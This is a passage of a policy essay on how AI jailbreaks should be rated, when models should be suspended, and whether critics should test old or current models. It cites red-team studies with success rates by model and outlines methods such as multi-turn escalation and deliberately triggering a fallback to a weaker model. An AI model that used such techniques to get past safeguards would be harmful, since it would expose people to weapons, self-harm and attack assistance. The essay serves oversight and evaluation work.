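The fix produced more false positives for programmers doing legitimate work. According to Anthropic, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from less capable models. If so, blocking it prevented little harm, and the fix mainly served to get the model back online. It is easier to justify as a precaution in case the technique would have worked on more dangerous requests.

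### A scale for jailbreaks

Much of the dispute was about whether this jailbreak was serious, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as modelled on CVSS, the system security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

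Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four properties and adds up the scores.

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

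The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the final level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it. This is a sensible rule because it helps stop companies from playing down embarrassing findings.

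Two hypothetical jailbreaks illustrate the scale. One gets a model to point out a single well-known flaw in an old program, and the other gets it to give expert help with attacks on many kinds of networks.

| Property | Minor jailbreak | Grave jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: free scanners find the same flaw | Top score: it speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Would be zero: it works on one flaw | Top score: it works on many kinds of attack |
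| Ease of weaponisation | Would be high: it works first time | Top score: one prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | Would be high: it is all over social media | Top score: it is all over social media |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The minor jailbreak could make headlines because anyone can copy it, but it doesn't warrant an emergency response. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon jailbreak would also score at or near the bottom.

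The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it just before then would have been serious, but today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Taking the date into account is right for deciding how urgently to respond to one finding. However, it also means that a jailbreak's severity rating can fall just because other companies have released dangerous models, which is the problem of rising baselines again.

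Adding the scores can rank a less serious trick above a more serious one. Suppose each property is scored from 0 to 4. A trick that is well known, easy and broad but helps attackers only slightly would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret trick that is just as easy and gives expert help with every kind of attack would score 4 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 12. Few people would call the first one worse. An assessor could raise the second score, but multiplying capability gain by the sum of the other scores would require fewer corrections.

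The draft also covers only hacking, and it sets no level at which a company or government should withdraw a model. Anthropic promises to start introducing preliminary countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A rule for withdrawal would also need to account for how long a fix will take and what users lose in the meantime. A CVSS score similarly rates how bad a flaw is but leaves each organisation to decide whether to unplug the affected machine.

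The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style system in November. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria very close to those in Anthropic's draft. A common scale would let a company and a government argue about the score rather than about what "serious" means. But developers wrote the Forum's system, and no government has to follow it.

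### Grounded aircraft and recalled medicines

Other regulators withdraw products under rules they wrote before the emergency. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and approved an inspection procedure 18 days later, so the interruption was about as long as Fable 5's.

| | Boeing 737 MAX 9 | Emergency suspension of a US medicine | Claude Fable 5 |
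|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | The FAA | The health secretary in person | The Commerce Department |
| On what evidence | An unsafe condition that is likely in other aircraft of the same design | An imminent hazard to public health | National security grounds, without published details |
| What ends it | Each aircraft passes the inspection | A decision after a fast-track hearing | A letter, without published conditions |

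Airlines knew what was wrong with the MAX 9 and what checks each aircraft had to pass before it could fly, but Fable 5's users didn't know what was wrong with the model or what test the repaired version had to pass. It is reasonable to keep a jailbreak secret while it still works, but the government could have published the test without revealing the technique.

A hosted AI model easily meets the FAA's evidence rule, because every user gets the same model. It is harder to decide whether the condition is unsafe at all, and aviation history shows the danger of waiting too long. The 737 MAX 8, an earlier version of the same aircraft, crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The FAA grounded it only after the second crash, later than the Chinese and European regulators did.

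American drug regulators mostly rely on companies to recall medicines voluntarily, and the health secretary's emergency power is a last resort. In 1977 the secretary used it against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a deadly build-up of acid in the blood, and gave doctors 90 days to switch patients to other treatments. Fable 5's users got no notice, although a warning period would also have given attackers time to use the jailbreak.

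A withdrawn medicine can also return under tighter controls. Biogen suspended sales of its multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri in 2005 after some patients developed a rare brain infection. The drug returned in 2006, but only for patients, doctors and pharmacies that enrolled in a monitoring programme. The partial return of Mythos 5 followed the same pattern.

On the night of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Four months later, it circulated a draft bill that would require the government to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model. Officials could hardly have proved that on June 12. A better law would let a regulator suspend a model for a few days on credible evidence, and require published reasons and an independent review for any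 extension. Under the invented figures above, such a law would have kept the useful part of the suspension and avoided most of the waste.

### Can "no jailbreaks" be the standard?

Anthropic warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, hardly any company could release a new model. It thinks making any model fully resistant is probably impossible, and it expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. The company benefits from a lenient standard, but evidence from elsewhere also supports one. FAR.AI tested four leading models in July under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. Yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure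 Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

A model that passes one test can fail another, and testing can't prove that it has no jailbreaks. If 10,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, a million attempts by the public would produce about 300 successes. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before its release, but the government heard of a jailbreak within three days.

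Such a standard would also discourage people from looking for jailbreaks. If any reported jailbreak can take a product off the market, a company has a reason to avoid learning about them, and a partner like Amazon has a reason not to report them. AI Frontiers argues that developers need better channels for outsiders to report jailbreaks, and those channels work only if a report normally leads to a fix.

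Medicine makers faced a similar problem in 1982, when somebody put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in Chicago shops and killed seven people. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles. US regulators then required packaging that would visibly show if anyone had opened it, but they did not require tamper-proof bottles because nobody could make them.

A workable standard for AI would likewise limit how cheap, broad and long-lasting a jailbreak can be. For example, it could require that skilled testers with a $100,000 budget find no universal jailbreak, that monitoring detects any successful jailbreak within a day, and that the provider fixes it within a week. FAR.AI proposes a minimum consisting only of defences that at least some developers already use, so no company could claim it is impossible to meet. A provider that fell below the minimum would have to restrict the affected abilities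 until it met the minimum again. It would have to withdraw the whole model only if it could not restrict those abilities separately.

Anthropic's admission that jailbreaks are inevitable also counts against the company in one respect, because a developer that expects a universal jailbreak has to decide before release whether the resulting harm would be tolerable. For most hacking, it probably would be for a few days, since the provider can fix the flaw and victims can repair much of the damage. For help with a pandemic virus, a single successful jailbreak might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the user would still have the information after the model was switched off.

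## Should critics judge the current model or older ones?

Providers can fix a hosted model within days, so critics often publish a failure after the company has replaced the version that failed. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a study with CNN on ten popular chatbots. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings, and eight of the ten were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports Google's reply that the researchers had used "an older model that no longer powers Gemini". Meta said it had fixed the problem.

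Google's reply was accurate in March, but the tests took place in November and December 2025. MobileSyrup, a technology news site, lists the Gemini version as 2.5 Flash, which was the app's default until mid-December. For most of the testing period, then, the researchers were testing the version most Gemini users were getting. Google also said that its current model responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts, but it based this on its own internal review.

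One argument for judging only the current model is that a parent choosing a chatbot, or a regulator deciding whether to restrict one, needs to know what it does today. Another is fairness, since a review of this year's car wouldn't be based on crash tests of one from 2019. A third is that a company gains little by fixing a fault if it gets the same criticism either way.

Older models stay in use long after companies stop advertising them. Companies include them in cheaper subscriptions, sell access to them through developer interfaces and use them as fallbacks. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, for instance, an older Opus model answers it. Nobody can recall open-weight models. Testing an older model is also the only way to check the company's claims about it.

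If critics could judge only the current model, a company could escape criticism by releasing new models often. For example, a company that replaced its model every two months could dismiss any test that took three months to run and publish, however bad the results.

### The flagship and the models behind it

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) describes how reporters tried one jailbreak on several OpenAI models, asking for help with things like explosives, poisons and biological weapons.

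| Model | How people could use it at the time | How often it gave harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 tests |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, after a user reached a message limit | 49% |
| o4-mini | An older option in ChatGPT | 93% |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Free to download | 243 of 250 tests (97.2%) |

Someone who tested only GPT-5 would have concluded that the jailbreak did not work on ChatGPT. Even for GPT-5, 20 refusals are limited evidence, because a model that complied one time in seven would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 20 times.

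The result for GPT-5-mini mattered most to ordinary users. ChatGPT switched free users to it after ten messages in five hours, and Plus subscribers after 160 messages in three hours. A free user who had a long conversation would therefore end up with weaker safeguards without choosing to. Someone who wanted the weaker safeguards only had to send ten harmless messages first. If attempts were independent, at least one of three tries on GPT-5-mini would succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.51^3).

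Of the four weak models, only o4-mini was more than a few days older than GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini together with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the two downloadable models two days earlier. A rule to "test the current model" would have been ambiguous because OpenAI had several current models with very different safeguards.

NBC also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, and all declined to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's main model declined too, so it would be unfair to conclude that its rivals were safer. A fair comparison would also have included the rivals' smaller and older models.

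These rates measure how often a model answered, not how dangerous its answers were. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Individual steps often looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions.

### When the newer model does worse

A few days after NBC's report, CCDH published a comparison in which GPT-5 did worse than the model it had replaced.

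OpenAI changed its training method for GPT-5, teaching the model to give as much help as it safely can with risky requests rather than either complying or refusing. OpenAI calls this "safe-completion". OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which could come from somebody preparing a July 4th display or building a bomb. OpenAI says the method improves both safety and helpfulness, especially for dual-use questions.

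CCDH sent the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%) harmful. GPT-5 also nearly always encouraged the user to continue the conversation (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). CCDH concluded that safe-completion was worse than refusals at preventing harmful answers, and urged EU regulators to intervene (MLex, *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says*, 2025).

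The difference of 11 answers is weak evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous than GPT-4o, because two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time if the answers were independent. The comparison is stronger evidence that GPT-5 was not much safer. Allowing for chance, its rate of harmful answers to prompts like these was at most about three percentage points lower than GPT-4o's. Most of the prompts were about people harming themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about misuse against others.

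OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect its early October improvements, which included parental controls, automatic switching to safer models, and an updated GPT-5 that was better at recognising distress. It added that CCDH had used the developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards.

GPT-5 had been in ChatGPT since August 7, so the updates could not have helped a teenager who used it in September, though they may well have protected users from October onwards. The point about the developer interface is a good reply to a claim about ChatGPT, but not to one about the many other apps that companies build on that interface. If CCDH tested both models through the same channel, the missing safeguards also would not explain why the newer model did worse.

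The name "GPT-5" can refer to more than one model. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI lists a fast model, gpt-5-main, as the successor to GPT-4o, but says that the developer interface gives direct access to the "thinking" model. A tester who requests GPT-5 through that interface may therefore get a different model from the one that replaced GPT-4o in the app.

The later study of violent plots used ChatGPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and ChatGPT was one of the eight chatbots that would help. The newer version had therefore not solved the wider problem, though this doesn't show that the October changes failed, because they were mainly for users in distress.

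### The app and the model underneath

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a Canadian study, provides the clearest evidence that an app and its underlying model can differ. It tested four chatbots on six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian online safety bill, including terrorism and cyberbullying of children. An AI attacker held conversations of up to 20 turns with each chatbot, in English and French, and gradually moved from innocent questions to harmful ones. Another AI model judged the answers, and 145 of 420 attacks succeeded.

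| Chatbot | Successful attacks through the developer interface | Successful attacks in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | about 7% |
| Meta AI | not available | 5% |

A critic who tested only the developer interface would have rated ChatGPT and Gemini as equally unsafe, although Gemini's app did much worse than ChatGPT's. The 62% for ChatGPT still matters to anyone who uses another company's app built on the same model.

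We also can't tell how much ChatGPT's own safeguards helped. The researchers tested GPT-5.3-chat through the developer interface, but the app mostly gave them the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the stronger GPT-5.5. The difference in results could come from the safeguards, the models or both.

Meta AI's low rate made it appear safe partly because it blocked requests that an honest user might make. Its filter stopped 87% of the conversations, often at the harmless opening question.

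Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so Steel and colleagues ran the same tests on both versions through the developer interface.

| Type of harm | Successful attacks on Gemini 3 Flash | Successful attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging a child to self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Cyberbullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Helping with terrorism, in English | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
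| Helping to make sexual images without consent | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All tests | 58% | 62% |

The overall rate hardly changed, but Google could have used these results to show that the new model was safer for children at risk of self-harm, and a critic could have used them to show that it was more dangerous for bullied children. The change also varied by language, with the success rate rising from 57% to 77% in English but falling from 60% to 47% in French.

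The results for each type of harm come from very few conversations, so they indicate a direction but not a reliable rate. Across the whole audit, repeated attempts at the same goal sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed in 27% of cases, partly because the AI attacker wrote new messages each time. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is gone.

FAR.AI's tests showed that some leading models had become much harder to break by July 2026. That month, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, recorded that ChatGPT had given users weapons instructions. The *Wall Street Journal* report on such answers covered a year of use, so some of the answers may have come from models OpenAI had already replaced.

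### Ability, safeguards and conduct

Whether an old test is still useful depends on what a critic wants to prove with it.

Old tests of ability usually understate today's hazard. Models generally get better at science and hacking, so if a 2025 model could give expert help with an attack, its successor probably could too if it had no safeguards. A reassuring result is much less likely to hold for later models. The Cambridge laboratory trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, but that is weak evidence about late-2026 models.

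Researchers may also have tested an old model in a way that hid what it could do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives the example of a programming test on which a leading model solves 80.8% of the problems. It estimates that downgrades such as using an older model and taking away its tools would together cut the score to about 10%. Six of the nine steps in that calculation are estimates rather than direct comparisons, so the exact figure is uncertain.

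However, newer models do not improve at every task. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compares chatbots' answers to the same 12 medical scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the advice closer to medical guidelines and others moved it further away.

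Old tests of *safeguards* can overstate today's risk if the company has since fixed the weakness, or understate it if the company has loosened the safeguards or attackers have found better jailbreaks. A model may become easier to jailbreak after its developer stops updating it, because attackers keep learning from each other.

Old tests of conduct remain valid as history, so later releases do not change the fact that o4-mini gave harmful answers in 93% of NBC's tests. OpenAI had said that the model passed its "most rigorous safety program" before its release in April 2025. NBC's result is a reason to give less weight to similar assurances until outsiders have checked them. It does not prove OpenAI's statement false, because a model can pass demanding tests and still fail against a jailbreak that nobody tried. Critics should also consider how quickly the company repairs the fault.

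| Claim | What to test |
|---|---|
| This app gives people dangerous help today | Every model the app now uses, including any it switches to after a message limit |
| Other products built on this company's models are unsafe | The models it still sells through its developer interface, old and new |
| AI can now help with this kind of attack | The most capable current model, with good tools and without safeguards |
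| The company's safeguards are improving | An old model and its direct successor, with the same prompts in the same channel |
| The company has fixed a reported fault | The repaired version, with the original prompts and new ones |
| A past safety assurance was unreliable | The version the company was describing, as users had it at the time |
| Downloaded copies are still dangerous | The old open-weight model, including altered copies |

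Critics and companies both sometimes use evidence about one model to support a claim about another. A critic who uses the 97.2% rate for OpenAI's downloadable models to show that ChatGPT is unsafe is relying on models that ChatGPT's users don't get. A company that answers criticism of a past assurance by pointing to its newest model has not addressed the criticism.

### How old the tested model is when results appear

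Academic studies typically appear much longer after a model's release than NBC's or CCDH's tests, which came about two months after GPT-5's release. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. In the median publication, the newest model tested was 474 days old. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Counting only tests of the current model would therefore disqualify nearly all of this research.

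Faster peer review would solve only part of the problem. Among journal articles with usable dates, the median time from submission to publication was 137 days, but the median model was already 299 days old at submission. In preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for a journal, the median model tested was 218 days old.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed medical research from January 2023 to June 2026 and found that the average time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication grew from about four months to 18. For the median randomised trial, the strongest type of study, the delay was 21 months.

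Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials lagged behind current models more because of which models researchers chose than because trials take time. About 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, randomised trials used models about as recent as those in other studies. That comparison included only 22 randomised trials, but it suggests that researchers could reduce the lag by choosing newer models or by planning trials so that they can change the model partway through.

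Gringras and Salahshoor measured the delay by ability instead of age. They compared the models tested in thousands of papers with the best model available at the time of testing. The median gap was about 1.3 times the difference in ability between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing each year. Most papers did not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed one six months before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and included a model with a known score, the gap remained but was only about a third as large.

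They also found that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. Generalizing this way can turn a modest result about an old model into a misleading headline. However, papers with negative conclusions did not use weaker models than papers with positive ones. This is evidence against the suspicion that critics deliberately choose old models, at least in academic research.

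Most of these papers cover medicine, law, education or programming, so the delay may be different for misuse tests. If it is similar, regulators who rely on published research will tend to underestimate what current models can do. They could adjust by assuming that current models are at least as dangerous as older ones were found to be, and by treating old findings of safety as out of date.

Better reporting would help readers make such adjustments. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full papers they examined gave a test date. They propose a 13-item checklist of details to report, and want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it. For a misuse test, the most useful details are the exact model version, the date, the settings and whether the tester used the app or the developer interface.

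### Who should rerun the test?

When a company announces a fix, it can usually rerun the test fastest, but it has an interest in passing. The original critic has the prompts and knows how they scored the answers, but may be reluctant to report that the problem has gone. The critic should probably rerun the test, with an independent laboratory settling any disagreement. The company would have to tell both which version contains the fix and which users have it.

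The critic should also keep some prompts secret. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to half of 120 prompts, and the critic shows the company 60 of the 120. If the repaired model fails on 5% of those 60 but on 45% of the 60 secret ones, the company has mostly blocked the particular prompts it saw. If it fails on about 5% of both sets, the repair is much more general.

A convincing rerun needs many attempts. Under the earlier rule for tests without failures, it takes about 300 refusals in a row to show that the true failure rate is below 1%. Automated testing makes this practical, but people should check a sample of the results because an AI judge can make mistakes.

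Steel and colleagues argue that their Gemini results show the need for repeated independent audits, because a product that passes once can fail after the next release. A regulator could require a new audit after every major model change and after any repair of a serious fault, but not after a small change to an app's appearance.

Past assurances are harder to check, because a company can withdraw a hosted model and leave outsiders with nothing to test. Companies could solve this by giving vetted researchers access to retired versions for a few years. Open-weight models are easier to recheck, because anyone with the files can repeat an old test.

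### Older cars and the knowledge of the time

A carmaker cannot answer a complaint about a dangerous older car by pointing out that its new model is safe, because that doesn't help people still driving the older one. In the United States, a maker that finds a safety defect must notify the owners and repair the cars for free if they were first sold within the past 15 years. Some airbags made by the Japanese company Takata became more dangerous with age. In 2016, US regulators warned that the airbags in certain Honda and Acura cars from 2001 to 2003 had up to a 50% chance of rupturing in a crash.

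The same reasoning supports holding AI companies responsible for older models they still offer. Companies should also be able to act more easily on hosted models than carmakers can on cars, because a carmaker has to persuade each owner to visit a garage.

Liability law often judges a product by what people knew when it went on sale. In the EU, a maker generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A new EU directive extends product liability to software, including AI, for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because the maker later releases a better one or an update. But a maker that still controls the product must also take account of what people learn while it has control, and it can be liable for failing to provide a necessary safety update.

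Critics could apply the same principle to o4-mini. They can fairly ask what OpenAI did after NBC told it about the jailbreak, but it would be unfair to blame the company for failing to anticipate it in April 2025, when nobody had yet thought of it. When NBC published its article, OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models, so NBC kept the prompt secret.

In US courts, a person suing a maker generally cannot use a later safety improvement as proof that the earlier product was defective, because courts don't want to discourage repairs. Critics of AI companies could likewise avoid treating every fix as an admission of guilt. The rule still lets an injured person sue over the earlier product using other evidence that it was unsafe.
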